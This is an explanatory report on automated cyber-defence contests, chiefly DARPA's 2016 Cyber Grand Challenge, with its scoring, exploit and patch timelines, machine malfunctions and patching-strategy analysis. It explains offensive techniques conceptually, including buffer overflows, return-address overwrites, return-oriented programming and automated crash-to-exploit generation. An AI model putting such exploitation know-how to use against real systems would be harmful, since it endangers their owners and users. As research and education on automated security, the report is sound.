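# Automated cyber contests and testbeds: what happened when machines attacked, patched and responded to each other

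## What an automated cyber contest is and how to read its results

An automated cyber contest is a competition or simulation in which programs attack and defend computer systems without human intervention during play. People write the programs and set the rules beforehand, then study the logs afterwards. The first large one took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, set seven programs against each other in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. According to *CGC*, DARPA's page on the programme, the aim was automated defence that works as fast as attackers can attack. DARPA has since run a second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge. TTCP, a defence-research partnership of five English-speaking countries, has run a series of network-defence contests called CAGE. By 2025, researchers were also having language-model agents attack one another.

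These cases all concern what happens when adversarial systems act on each other without a human approving each move. Ordinary security work offers limited evidence on this. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), attacking agents have more autonomy than defending agents, because defenders often need a person's approval. Contests remove that approval step for both sides. But they differ greatly in how much the two sides can do to each other, and in one of the largest the competitors had no contact, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of contest produced it.

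### Flaws, exploits, patches and availability

Suppose a server program asks each visitor for a name and sets aside 16 bytes of memory to hold it, but the programmer forgot to check the name's length. If a visitor sends 200 characters, the program copies all of them, and the last 184 overwrite whatever is in the neighbouring memory. Often the program crashes. But that memory may hold the address from which the program will continue after reading the name, and an attacker can craft an input that replaces this address, making the program run instructions the attacker has chosen.

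The missing length check is a vulnerability, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its glossary as a weakness that someone could exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. The well-chosen input is an exploit. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw, here perhaps one line that cuts every name off at 16 bytes. Availability is how well the service still works, and whether it is fast enough, after a defensive change. A patch that rejects all names longer than five letters would stop this attack but also turn away many visitors. Switching the server off would stop every attack, but nobody could use the service.

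A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds such flaws, proves them and patches them with no human help during play. Proof is needed so that a referee can decide, without argument, whether a flaw is real. Contests therefore ask for a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the flaw under the referee's rules. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Cyber Challenge's version as an input that makes the program behave abnormally, for instance by crashing. The 200-character name would qualify. Such an input is far less than a working attack, so the number of proved flaws doesn't measure how many break-ins occurred.

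### Capture the flag

Human hackers played this kind of game for twenty years before machines did. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, traces it to "wargames" in military and hacker circles and notes that the DEF CON conference has held a well-known contest since 1996. Organisers write programs with deliberate vulnerabilities and hide a secret string of text, the flag, behind each one. A team hands in the flag to show that it exploited the vulnerability.

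Most events today use the jeopardy format, a board of separate puzzles that every team attempts on its own. A team cannot slow down another team or damage its puzzles, and solving a puzzle does not prevent others from solving it.

The older format is the attack-defence contest, in which each side runs the same vulnerable services, protects its own and attacks the others'. *Poster* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026) describes twenty years of playing and organising such contests at the Technical University of Berlin. Each team receives an identical virtual machine with about eight services. A team that finds a flaw has to patch its own copy of the service without breaking it, while exploiting the flaw on the other teams' machines. The organisers plant new flags every round, so a team has to automate its exploit and run it repeatedly against all opponents, usually for around eight hours. Programs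 therefore already do the repetitive part of the attacking in human contests, but people find the flaws, write the exploits and decide what to patch. A cyber reasoning system has to take over those jobs.

Without a penalty for downtime, a team could win by shutting down its own services. *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016) describes how the DEF CON organisers periodically test every team's services and heavily penalise teams whose services are down. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a test suite for AI agents, checks each service every 60 seconds. A team earns 13 points a round for a service that works and has its flags intact, and loses 5 for one that is unreachable or only partly working. An attacker gets 100 points for a flag from an ordinary user account and 200 for one that requires full control of the machine. A patch that breaks a service can therefore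 do more harm than the flaw it fixes, because the team ends up 18 points a round worse off than with a working service. After six rounds that difference is 108 points, more than an opponent earns for an ordinary user's flag.

A total score in this format combines attack, defence and uptime, so a team can place well largely by not breaking its own services. The score also depends on the other teams. Janse van Rensburg and Baker point out that a much stronger team can seize servers early and make them nearly impenetrable, leaving weaker teams without any successful exploits all day. Those weaker teams might look competent against different opponents.

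### How the machines find flaws and choose moves

Before language models arrived, much of the work of finding flaws relied on two techniques that are still in use. One is fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly on inputs that its author may not have expected and watching for trouble. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to 1990 and a program that fed its targets streams of random characters. Many later fuzzers start from a few valid inputs, alter them, and keep any altered version that reaches code that earlier inputs missed. A separate check, called the bug oracle, determines whether a run broke a security rule; the simplest one only detects crashes. A fuzzer would probably find the flaw in the name-reading server quickly, since any sufficiently long input triggers it.

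Fuzzing is bad at finding flaws that only one exact value triggers. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the example of a function that doubles its input x and does something interesting only if the result is 12. A four-byte input can take more than four billion values, so random guesses will seldom hit the right one. Symbolic execution runs the program with a symbol in place of the number. Each time the code branches, the tool records the condition for going each way. The interesting branch has the condition 2x = 12, and a constraint solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions) returns x = 6. However, every further branch can double the number of paths, so ten independent yes-or-no checks give 1,024 paths and thirty give over a billion. Engineers therefore often combine the two methods, running the fuzzer until it stops reaching new code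 and then using the solver to find an input that gets further. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) credits the Cyber Grand Challenge with bringing symbolic execution to a wider audience.

Defending a whole network means deciding, turn after turn, which machine to inspect, which suspicious process to kill, and when to wipe and restore a machine, rather than reading code for bugs. The CAGE contests pose this problem in a simulator where a red agent attacks and a blue agent defends. Many entrants train the blue agent by reinforcement learning, which *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) describes as learning from interaction with an environment to achieve long-term goals. The agent observes what it can of the network's state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many simulated games, training shifts it towards actions that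 led to higher total rewards.

What the agent learns depends on how it is scored. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version in which the blue agent loses 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary machine on which the attacker has administrator rights, 1 per turn for each such server, 10 when the attacker disrupts the most important server, and 1 whenever it restores a machine. Restoring a server therefore saves as many points as it loses after one turn, while restoring an ordinary machine takes ten turns to do so, unless the attacker would have used that machine to reach a server. The agent learns these trade-offs from the rewards and from the behaviour of the attacker it trained against, rather than being programmed with them.

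A language-model agent needs no such training for a particular game. A language model takes in text and returns text. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) explains that an agent puts the model in a loop: the agent observes the current state, chooses an action such as running a scanner or writing a patch, carries it out, and reasons over the result before choosing the next. These agents have already changed contests between human teams. Schneider and colleagues write that teams playing without AI now have almost no chance of winning.

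### Four degrees of interaction

For this report, the most important difference between contests is how much participants can affect each other. In a parallel contest, systems work on the same tasks separately, and only their scores are compared. Jeopardy games work this way, as did the AI Cyber Challenge. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a finalist team's technical report, explains that each system in that challenge worked independently on software supplied by the organisers, whereas the 2016 systems had attacked and analysed each other's programs.

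A scripted opponent takes actions, but its designers fix its behaviour in advance and it does not learn. CAGE's simulator includes one attacker that starts with the layout of the network and another that starts with no information and scans its way from subnet to subnet. An adaptive opponent changes its behaviour in response to the other side. If the defender hardens one route, for example, an adaptive attacker looks for another. In a direct exchange among several adaptive opponents, a third party may benefit from a fight between two others.

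Success on one of these is usually not evidence of success on the next. A high score in a parallel contest shows that a system finds and fixes flaws in code that nobody is attacking at the time. It doesn't show whether the system would spot an intrusion, patch quickly enough, or avoid breaking its own services under pressure.

The difficulty with a scripted opponent is subtler, because there is an attacker and the defender does beat it. Training against a fixed attacker pushes the defender towards a best response, the strategy that does best against one given opponent strategy. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper, which loses every round to an opponent who notices and switches to scissors. A blue agent with an excellent record against one script may have learned to defend networks or only to beat that script, and we can't tell which from the record.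 Testing it on a second script helps somewhat, but that script won't search for the agent's weaknesses either.

Another reason results from two-player contests do not generalize to larger ones is that some moves require a third player. In a ricochet attack, a system captures an exploit used against it and uses it against a different player. In patch-based exploit generation, a system studies a rival's patch, works out which flaw it fixes, and attacks players that have not yet patched that flaw. With more than two players, patching can therefore help a player's opponents attack each other, which affects the decision of when to patch.

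Winning a crowded contest may reflect weak opponents more than a strong winner, and a fixed set of tasks measures the ability to find flaws more cleanly. But Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that static benchmarks miss the dynamics between live adversaries, so they ran attack-defence matches between language-model agents.

| When | Case | Who faced whom | Degree of interaction |
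|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2016 | Cyber Grand Challenge, final | Seven cyber reasoning systems, each against the other six | Direct exchange among several adaptive opponents |
| August 2021 to February 2023, then a fourth challenge | CAGE challenges | Entrants' blue agents against the organisers' red agents | Scripted opponent |
| 2023 to 2025, final in August 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge | Seven finalist systems on the same software projects, with no contact | Parallel contest |
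| Published October 2025 | Matches run by Balassone and colleagues | Two teams, each with one attacking and one defending agent | Adaptive opponent |

Two of these placements involve some judgement. The 2016 systems could change course during play, but only within strategies their developers had written beforehand, so they were adaptive only in a fairly limited sense. The language-model agents have more freedom because the loop lets them revise a plan after every command, but determining whether they respond to the opposing team in a 15-minute match requires reading the match logs.

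The scale also does not measure realism. The 2016 final had the most contact between opponents, but its machines competed over custom-made programs on a special operating system. The AI Cyber Challenge had the least contact, but its finalists worked on real open-source software in C and Java, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had, however, planted most of the flaws.

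## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge: rules and final

DARPA chose the seven finalists more than a year before the final, in a qualifying event where entrants worked separately. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, the public archive of the contest, each entrant received 131 previously unseen programs on 3 June 2015 and had 24 hours to find and fix their flaws. Any input that crashed a program counted as proof of a flaw. The final was harder because each machine had to turn crashes into working attacks on six rivals while keeping its own copies of the same programs running.

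### An operating system with seven calls

When a program needs something from outside its own memory, such as a file or a network message, it makes a system call to the operating system. Linux has more than 300 of these calls, and a symbolic-execution tool needs a model of what each one does. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) describes how DARPA avoided this work by building DECREE, an operating system with only seven calls. One ends the program, two send and receive data, one waits for data, two reserve and release memory, and one supplies random numbers. There were no files, so a program could not store anything between runs. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that many members of the team, which came third, thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

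Several groups wrote the programs for the contest, all of them network services in C or C++. Each contained at least one memory flaw that an attacker could trigger over the network, and the machines received only the compiled code. The services existed nowhere else, so their flaws endangered nobody outside the contest. For the same reason, success against them is fairly weak evidence of how the machines would have handled a web browser. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues expected that the 2016 prototypes, including their own, would have struggled with real-world software.

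### Rounds, a referee and patches in plain view

The game ran in rounds of at least five minutes, with 270 seconds for attacks and tests and at least 30 seconds for scoring. Up to 30 programs could be active at once, and every team started with an identical copy of each. Each program stayed active for at least 15 rounds according to Lunge Technology, or at least 10 according to Team Shellphish.

Each machine sent its attacks and patches to a DARPA server, which refereed the contest and ran the attacks against the rivals' copies of the programs. The machines never connected to each other. An attack submitted in round 10 ran in round 11, but a patch submitted in round 10 put that team's copy of the program out of service for round 11 and took effect in round 12. In the meantime, the six rivals could download the patched program and look for a way around the patch.

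DARPA called this openness consensus evaluation. Without it, a machine could have protected itself by shuffling a program's memory layout, which breaks any attack that relies on the old layout but leaves the flaw in place. A rival that can read the patched program can adjust its attack. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, adds that a rival could copy a good patch and submit it as its own. The machines seem to have used the access sparingly. Team Shellphish gave rivals' patched programs only a quick analysis because it feared they contained code to crash or clog its tools, and it knew of no team that had analyzed them more thoroughly.

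A machine could also submit a network filter, a rule that blocks traffic matching some pattern. Like patches, filters took a program out of service for a round, and rivals could read them. Only two teams used them in the final, because a filter could slow a program down by an amount nobody could measure beforehand.

The referee did not tell a machine when a rival had broken into one of its programs. The machine could monitor most of the traffic sent to its programs and whether any program had crashed. But the referee mixed the attacks with up to 1,050 ordinary test requests per program, so the machine had to pick out the hostile traffic itself.

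For the final, DARPA also tightened the definition of a proof of vulnerability. An attacking program could make the target crash with two chosen values in the processor, one of them in the register that holds the address of the next instruction. This demonstrated the kind of control an intruder needs to take over a program. The referee and the attacking program agreed on the values only when the attack ran, so an accidental crash would not pass. Alternatively, the attacking program could demonstrate data theft by reading four consecutive bytes from a secret area of the target's memory. Team Shellphish counts each success as a captured flag. The machines did not have to do anything with a program after breaking into it.

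### How a round earned points

Each team received a score for every active program in every round. fuzyll, in *the only winning move*, a blog post by a player who had trouble finding the formula in print, eventually located it in DARPA's brochure for the event:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability runs from 0 to 1 and is the lower of two scores, one for how many of the program's functions still work and one for its speed and resource use. Security is 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the team's copy during that round, and 1 if at least one did. Evaluation is 1 plus the share of rivals that the team's own attack hit, so hitting two of six gives 1.33 and hitting all six gives 2.

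A program therefore earns 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 points in a round if it runs perfectly, no rival attacks it successfully, and its team does not successfully attack any rival's copy. If one rival breaks in, the program earns 100. Further break-ins by other rivals don't lower its score, though each successful attacker gains points. The maximum is 400, which requires a team to attack all six rivals successfully while its own program runs perfectly and is not breached. In the round after a team submits a patch, the program's availability is 0, so it scores 0.

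Most of the points came from keeping programs running. 82 programs, each scoring 200 points a round for 15 rounds, would total 246,000 points, and all seven final scores were within 10 per cent of that figure.

DARPA kept part of the availability formula secret to stop teams from tuning their patches to it. Teams knew that a patch could increase the program's file size by up to 20 per cent, and its running time and memory use by up to 5 per cent each, without penalty. They did not know how larger increases would be scored. Team Shellphish found its own speed measurements so unreliable that its machine did not test its patches' performance during the game.

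### The final of 4 August 2016

The game began just after nine in the morning in Las Vegas and lasted nine hours and twelve minutes. Each machine ran on 64 air-gapped servers that DARPA supplied and placed on a stage, and its builders could only watch. Team Shellphish counts 95 rounds and Lunge Technology counts 96, so the average round lasted about five and three-quarter minutes. The counts probably differ because the numbering started at 0, which would make round 95 the ninety-sixth. Team Shellphish's own figures fit this explanation. It reports that the winning machine, Mayhem, captured its last flag in round 49, but also that two of Mayhem's 187 flags came after the first 49 rounds. Both can be true if round 49 was the fiftieth.

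The machines proved flaws in 20 of the 82 sets of programs, according to totals by the security researcher Chris Eagle that are reported in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017). Most of these flaws were stack overflows, the kind of error that an unchecked name length can cause. Eagle recognised only one legitimate successful attack on the heap, the memory that a program reserves as it runs.

Team Shellphish's paper gives the scores and counts the successes:

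| Machine (team) | Final score | Flags captured: first 49 rounds / whole game | Programs it exploited: first 49 rounds / whole game | Own programs that rivals exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 185 / 187 | 10 / 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 66 / 214 | 2 / 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 206 / 402 | 6 / 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus (DeepRed) | 251,759 | 154 / 265 | 3 / 6 | 15 |
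| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 59 / 392 | 3 / 9 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 20 / 22 | 1 / 2 | 18 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 101 / 210 | 5 / 6 | 17 |

The final ranking did not match the machines' results in either attack or defence. Mayhem won with fewer flags than any machine except Jima. Mechanical Phish captured the most flags and lost the fewest programs but came third, mainly because it patched nearly everything, which repeatedly took its programs out of service. Jima captured 22 flags, about an eighteenth of Galactica's total, but its score was less than half a per cent below Galactica's.

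Mayhem grew out of more than a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley, who led the team, describes how it worked. Fuzzing found 67 per cent of its bugs and symbolic execution found the rest, though symbolic execution often reached a promising part of a program first and the fuzzer continued from there. For defence, Mayhem prepared a generally hardened version of each program and, where it had found a crash, a patch for that spot. It generated test cases from the original program and replayed them on every candidate replacement to see what had broken or slowed down. If a patch reduced performance by more than 5 per cent, Mayhem might leave the flawed original in place unless it had reason to think someone was attacking the program.

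The company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia built Xandra. MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists them as joint developers of PEASOUP, an automatic software-hardening technology. Xandra exploited only four programs but defended well, losing fewer flags than any other machine. Shellphish, a rival team, suspected that Xandra could recognise an attack and patched only then, but this is a guess.

About a dozen people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built Mechanical Phish, most of it in three months. It alternated between a fuzzer and symbolic execution to find crashes, then tried to turn each crash into an attack. If the fuzzer's input overruns a 20-byte space for a name, for example, Mechanical Phish retraces the crash symbolically and finds that bytes 21 to 24 end up as the address of the next instruction. It then uses a constraint solver to produce an input whose first 20 bytes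 are attack code and whose next four are the address of that code. The method doesn't require knowing why the program is faulty, but it fails when an attacker must first put the program into a particular state, which human attackers often do.

Its patches were equally generic. One of them scrambled every stored return address with a random number when a function started and unscrambled it when the function ended. An attacker who overwrote the address without knowing the number would send the program to an unpredictable location, usually crashing it. This protected against many overflows that Mechanical Phish had never found.

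### SQL Slammer, round by round

MIT Lincoln Laboratory hosts the corpus, which lists the attacks on each program by round, attacker, target and result. *CROMU 00094*, by the company Cromulence, is the entry for its replica of the service that the SQL Slammer worm attacked in January 2003. Zurier (2016) recalls in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* that the worm took out 75,000 systems in under ten minutes. It got in by sending a request that the service copied into a 64-byte space without checking the length. Cromulence rated the flaw easy to find, prove and patch.

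| Round | Successful attacks | Machines with defences in place |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Xandra on all six rivals; Rubeus on Mayhem and Mechanical Phish | None |
| 4 | Xandra on four rivals; Rubeus, Mayhem and Mechanical Phish on three each | Crspy |
| 5 | Five machines on Jima; four on Mayhem | Crspy, Galactica, Mechanical Phish, Rubeus, Xandra |
| 6 to 8 | All six rivals on Jima | All except Jima |
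| 9 | All six rivals on Jima; Mayhem on Xandra | All except Jima |
| 10 and 11 | All six rivals on Jima | All except Jima |

Nobody attacked Xandra or Rubeus in round 4, probably because both were out of service while their patches went in. Mayhem's attacks in round 3 failed against every rival. It hit three of them in round 4 but left its own copy vulnerable until round 6. In round 9 it got through Xandra's defences, the only success against a defended copy up to round 11, but the same attack failed in the next two rounds. Jima attacked its rivals in all of these rounds and never succeeded.

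The sixth machine had a defence in place three rounds, or roughly 17 minutes, after Xandra's first successful attack. If defences had spread this quickly in 2003, the original worm would have reached far fewer vulnerable machines. But the flaw was about as simple as such flaws get. Even so, one of the seven machines remained vulnerable, and each of the other six attacked it successfully every time.

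The order of events also does not show how much the machines discovered for themselves. Xandra attacked every rival in round 3, which left a working attack in each rival's recorded traffic. Mayhem and Mechanical Phish first succeeded in round 4, Galactica in round 5 and Crspy in round 6. They may have found the flaw independently or learned it from the attacks they received. Mechanical Phish certainly could learn this way, since it gave recorded traffic to its fuzzer as a starting point. The security specialist Dave Aitel raised this problem in a mailing-list exchange reproduced in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Wiens, 2017). He argued that because the machines could watch each other's attacks, the data do not separate what they found themselves from what they copied.

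The contest moved more slowly on a harder program, in which Cromulence replicated a Windows flaw that attackers had used in 2008 to spread a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The flaw got around a common protection against overflows, and Cromulence rated it medium in difficulty. Jima, Mayhem and Rubeus attacked from round 2 and failed for nine rounds. In round 11, Mayhem broke into Galactica and Jima, neither of which had defences. From round 11 to round 25, its attack on those two worked in eight of the 15 rounds. In the same period it got through Crspy's defences twice, Mechanical Phish's once and Xandra's never. Mechanical Phish had put its defences in place by round 3, long before any machine had a working attack. Generic patching therefore reduced the danger considerably but did not remove it.

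### Famous flaws and unplanned ones

The result that most impressed DARPA involved a replica of an old flaw in crackaddr, a function in the Sendmail email server that reads addresses containing nested brackets. The function keeps a marker for the end of its output space. It should move the marker back one place at each opening bracket, to reserve room for the closing one, and forward again when the bracket closes. In one case it skips the backward step, so each such pair of brackets pushes the marker one place too far forward. With enough pairs, the function writes beyond its space.

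The flaw is hard to detect automatically because no single step looks wrong, and a tool that follows every combination of brackets soon has too many to handle. Cromulence's *CROMU_00098* recounts that in 2011 the researcher Thomas Dullien presented it as a flaw that automatic code analysis could not detect. He wrote a simplified version to show this, and it became a standard test. By the time of the contest, some tools could solve the simplified version, but none had solved the original.

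The replica was in play from round 33 to round 47. From round 34 onwards, Jima, Mayhem and Rubeus each attacked all six rivals in every round, and all 252 attacks failed. In round 46, about an hour and a quarter after the replica appeared, Mechanical Phish broke into Crspy, Mayhem, Rubeus and Xandra. In round 47 it broke into every rival except Crspy, which had a defence in place by then.

Mechanical Phish cannot have copied this attack, since no other machine had a working one. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, quotes DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, calling the result "a huge thing", and one of the event's commentators called the flaw the Everest of program analysis. Still, it was one success by one machine, on an operating system built to make such analysis easier. Cromulence says the replica closely imitates the original and adds some complexity, so the function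 itself is at least no simpler.

Another replica copied Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read secrets from the memory of web servers. The flaw went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years, until 2014, and DARPA (2016) says about half a million servers were vulnerable. Zurier reports that six of the seven machines patched the replica and one proved the flaw, all in minutes. For Slammer, six patched and six proved. At least five machines therefore patched the Heartbleed replica without proving the flaw, presumably through general hardening like Mechanical Phish's. Their patches had to withstand only one attacker, because only one machine had a working attack.

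The machines also found flaws that the organisers had not planned. Communications of the ACM reports that the machines defended against these as well, and by Eagle's totals at least five of the 20 programs that were successfully attacked had unintended flaws. Finding these flaws is better evidence of real discovery than finding the replicas, because the machines' builders knew the history of Slammer and crackaddr and could have prepared for flaws of that type, but not for mistakes that the programs' own authors had missed.

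### Did the machines respond to each other?

Much of the attacking in these records looks mechanical, with a machine sending the same kind of failing attack at every rival, round after round, whatever the rival does. Jordan Wiens, who helped to analyse the final afterwards, found one sequence in which two machines, which he does not name, seemed to be responding to each other.

The first machine exploited an overflow by placing its own code in the target's memory, and disguised the address of the secret data it was reading. The second machine responded in the shortest time the rules allowed, with a patch that stopped the program from running code in that part of memory. The first machine then rebuilt its attack from fragments of the program's existing code (return-oriented programming), which the patch did not stop. But the new attack sent the address of the secret data undisguised. The second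 machine added a network filter that blocked traffic containing the first bytes of that address, and the attack stopped working. Wiens judges that all of this took less time than very good human attackers would have needed to exploit the flaw even once.

Wiens cautions that the patch's timing may have been luck, because the patch belonged to a standard set that the defending team applied to some programs anyway. The attacker's second version may also have been just the next technique on a fixed list. The organisers could not see inside the machines. Some of the teams that Wiens asked did not know why their own machines had acted as they did, because the machines had kept too few logs or nobody could tell which component had started an action.

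Galactica attacked the crackaddr program only three times in 15 rounds. It attacked Mechanical Phish in round 36, when that machine's patch first appeared, and again in round 42, when the patch had gone. It attacked Crspy in round 47, when Crspy's defence appeared. All three attacks failed. Their timing also suggests that Galactica was reacting to changes in its rivals' programs, but the purpose of the attacks is unclear.

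### Malfunctions

None of the machines had played a game as long as the final. In the months before it, DARPA offered practice sessions with the real referee at unannounced times, but these lasted about half an hour, or five rounds. Faults that took hours to build up were therefore likely to appear first during the final, when nobody could repair them.

Mayhem's breakdown was the most visible. It captured its last flag in round 49 and was out of action for most of the second half. By then it had exploited ten programs, more than any rival. A similar breakdown would have ended a human team's chances, but Mayhem lost little besides attack points. Its programs kept running and earning points, so its lead lasted to the end.

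Mechanical Phish had several faults. A scheduling error made it download the entire record of network traffic every minute, until the job grew too large to finish, and it analysed traffic from only the first 15 rounds. A line of test code left in by accident stopped one of its attack tools from working on services made up of several programs. It found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced attacks for only 15. Another error made it submit different patches for the same program in successive rounds, and each one took the program out of service again. It patched 78 program sets but had to withdraw ten patches because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. In tests before the final, the combined rate of these two failures had been under 2 per cent.

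In round 39, Mechanical Phish patched one program, and over the next two rounds the referee measured a sharp slowdown in all the other programs it had patched earlier. Mechanical Phish was designed to restore the original version of any program whose patched version performed below a threshold, and never to patch that program again. It did this to all of the slowed programs. In the record for crackaddr, its defences are present until round 41 and missing from round 42. Its own copy of crackaddr was therefore unprotected in round 46, when it broke into its rivals' copies.

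Team Shellphish attributed the slowdown to interference between the referee's measurements, and members of two other teams told Shellphish of similar trouble. If that is right, the patches were probably fine, and an automatic rule removed a machine's defences because of a bad measurement, with no attacker involved. A person might have wondered why so many unrelated programs had slowed down at once, but the rule applied to each program separately.

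Measured availability also differed between teams when it should have been the same. No team could have patched a program in its first round, yet Team Shellphish calculated average availability for that round ranging from 0.998 for Jima to 0.982 for Mechanical Phish. It concluded that these differences could not have cost Mayhem its victory but could have changed the order of the teams below it. The margin between third and fourth place was about 1 per cent, and DARPA confirmed Mechanical Phish's third place only on 7 August, after three days of checking.

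Mechanical Phish's patches contained code that would freeze a widely used emulator, a program that imitates a computer, to stop rivals from using it to study the patches. The organisers' display system relied on the same emulator and froze when it tried to show an attack on one of the patched programs.

### Mayhem among humans

The human contest at DEF CON began on 5 August, the day after the machines' final. Its organisers had adopted the same format for that year, including consensus evaluation, so that the winning machine could take part. LegitBS's *cgc glossary* had announced the change. Mayhem entered as its own team.

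Mechanical Phish also played, supporting Shellphish's human members, and the combined team finished tenth. It recorded their interactions with a program and gave them to its fuzzer, which could then reach code it had not reached alone. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that more than half of the vulnerabilities the team found came from the machine working on human input.

Mayhem finished last of the 15 teams, with 72,047 points against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners. Walker had said beforehand that any finish except last would be shocking. Mayhem was still ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. Brumley, who also mentored a leading human team, recalls that its members once suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, while Mayhem did so in a fraction of a second.

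## Attack, patch or wait: what later analysis of the 2016 final found

In every round of the 2016 final, each machine had to decide, for every program, whether to attack its rivals' copies using flaws it had found, replace its own copy with a patched one, or leave things as they were. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Tiffany Bao, who studied these choices as a doctoral student, as saying that "we don't have automatic strategy yet". DARPA published the scores and attack results for every round, so researchers can estimate how other choices would have scored.

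Attacking was the easier decision, because the rules set no penalty for a failed attack. A machine could attack each rival's copy of a program up to ten times a round. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an article by four of the contest's organisers, reports that one machine guessed at the secret bytes when it had no working attack, and one guess was right. But on at least two occasions, the same machine replaced a working attack with a guess and stopped scoring. The main reason to hold an attack back was that a rival might copy it from the network traffic. Team Shellphish considered this but chose a "Total War" strategy of attacking anyway, because its machine could not tell which rivals already had an attack.

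### What a patch cost and what it saved

Patching was harder to judge. Not counting points for attacks, a fully working program earned 200 points a round, or 100 if a rival broke in. It earned nothing in the round after a patch. Price and colleagues explain that the organisers also intended this lost round to imitate the cost of downtime in real businesses.

A machine that patches a program nobody is attacking loses the 200 points the program would have earned during the lost round. Each later round in which the patch stops a break-in saves 100 points, so the patch has to stop break-ins in two rounds to make up the loss. If a rival is already breaking in every round, the program would have earned only 100 points in the lost round, so one protected round is enough. A machine's own successful attacks multiply all these amounts equally, so they don't change the number of rounds needed.

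Patching in advance improves a machine's score on average only if the chance of a break-in, multiplied by the number of rounds it would last, is more than two. If rivals will eventually break into 70 per cent of programs, an average break-in would have to last about three rounds for advance patching to be worthwhile. In the final, rivals proved flaws in 20 of the 82 programs, or 24 per cent, and at that rate a break-in would have to last more than eight rounds. Patching is less worthwhile if it slows the program. Losing 5 per cent of availability lowers the score by 10 points a round, or 150 points over 15 rounds, which helps explain why Brumley and the rest of the Mayhem team sometimes preferred to leave a flawed original in place.

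### Shellphish replays its own game

Shellphish considered four rules before the final: never patch, patch when attacked, patch after attacking others, and always patch. The team thought patching when attacked would be best in principle but could not make it work. A crash did not necessarily mean an attack, and replaying recorded traffic to check was unreliable because the programs behaved in complicated ways.

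Shellphish chose to always patch because it assumed that rivals would break into about 70 per cent of the programs. Entrants had crashed roughly that share in the qualifying event, where a crash was enough, and Shellphish's own machine, Mechanical Phish, was exploiting about the same share of DARPA's practice programs. In a program's second round, Mechanical Phish checked whether it had an attack ready. If it did, it waited one round so that the attack could run. Otherwise it patched immediately. It made 107 submissions, one fewer than Galactica, and Shellphish estimates that it lost around 17,000 points from downtime alone.

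Other teams had trouble with the same decision. Price and colleagues describe three unnamed teams. One generally replaced a program only after signs of a break-in, but kept the replacement even when the referee reported that it was scoring nothing, because at the last minute the builders had removed the code for handling this. Another replaced all but three of its programs, apparently regardless of attacks, and a third replaced half. The organisers think that patching in advance makes sense when working attacks are common, but that in this final a machine would have scored more by patching only after a successful attack.

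Shellphish recalculated its score under two of the rules it had rejected. The first was never to patch. Shellphish assumed that once any machine had successfully attacked a program, the same attack would have worked against Mechanical Phish in that round and every later one. On that assumption, Mechanical Phish would have scored 267,065 points, enough for second place. The second rule was to patch only after launching its own attack. Under that rule it would have scored 271,506 points, 1,464 more than Mayhem and enough for first place. Shellphish actually finished third. The second-place prize was $250,000 larger than the one it received, and the first-place prize was $1.25 million larger.

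The second rule probably helps mostly by reducing patching. Mechanical Phish produced attacks for only 15 programs, so it would have patched about 15 programs instead of 78.

The claim to first place is fragile, however, because the calculation keeps the rivals' scores unchanged. A machine that patches fewer programs gives its rivals more to attack, and each extra success against Mechanical Phish would have earned Mayhem up to 33 points, a sixth of 200. Forty-four such successes would have erased the margin, and Mayhem captured 187 flags in the actual game. The machine that never patched has a somewhat safer claim to second place, since its margin over Xandra is about 5,000 points.

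### A machine that did nothing

Shellphish also calculated what a machine would have scored if it had connected to the game and then neither attacked nor patched. fuzyll (2016) did the same independently. Both found that it would have come third.

| Strategy | Calculated by | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Phish as it played | Actual result | 254,452 | Third |
| Mechanical Phish, never patching | Team Shellphish | 267,065 | Second |
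| Mechanical Phish, patching only after attacking | Team Shellphish | 271,506 | First |
| Doing nothing | Team Shellphish | 255,678 | Third |
| Doing nothing | fuzyll | 258,500 | Third |

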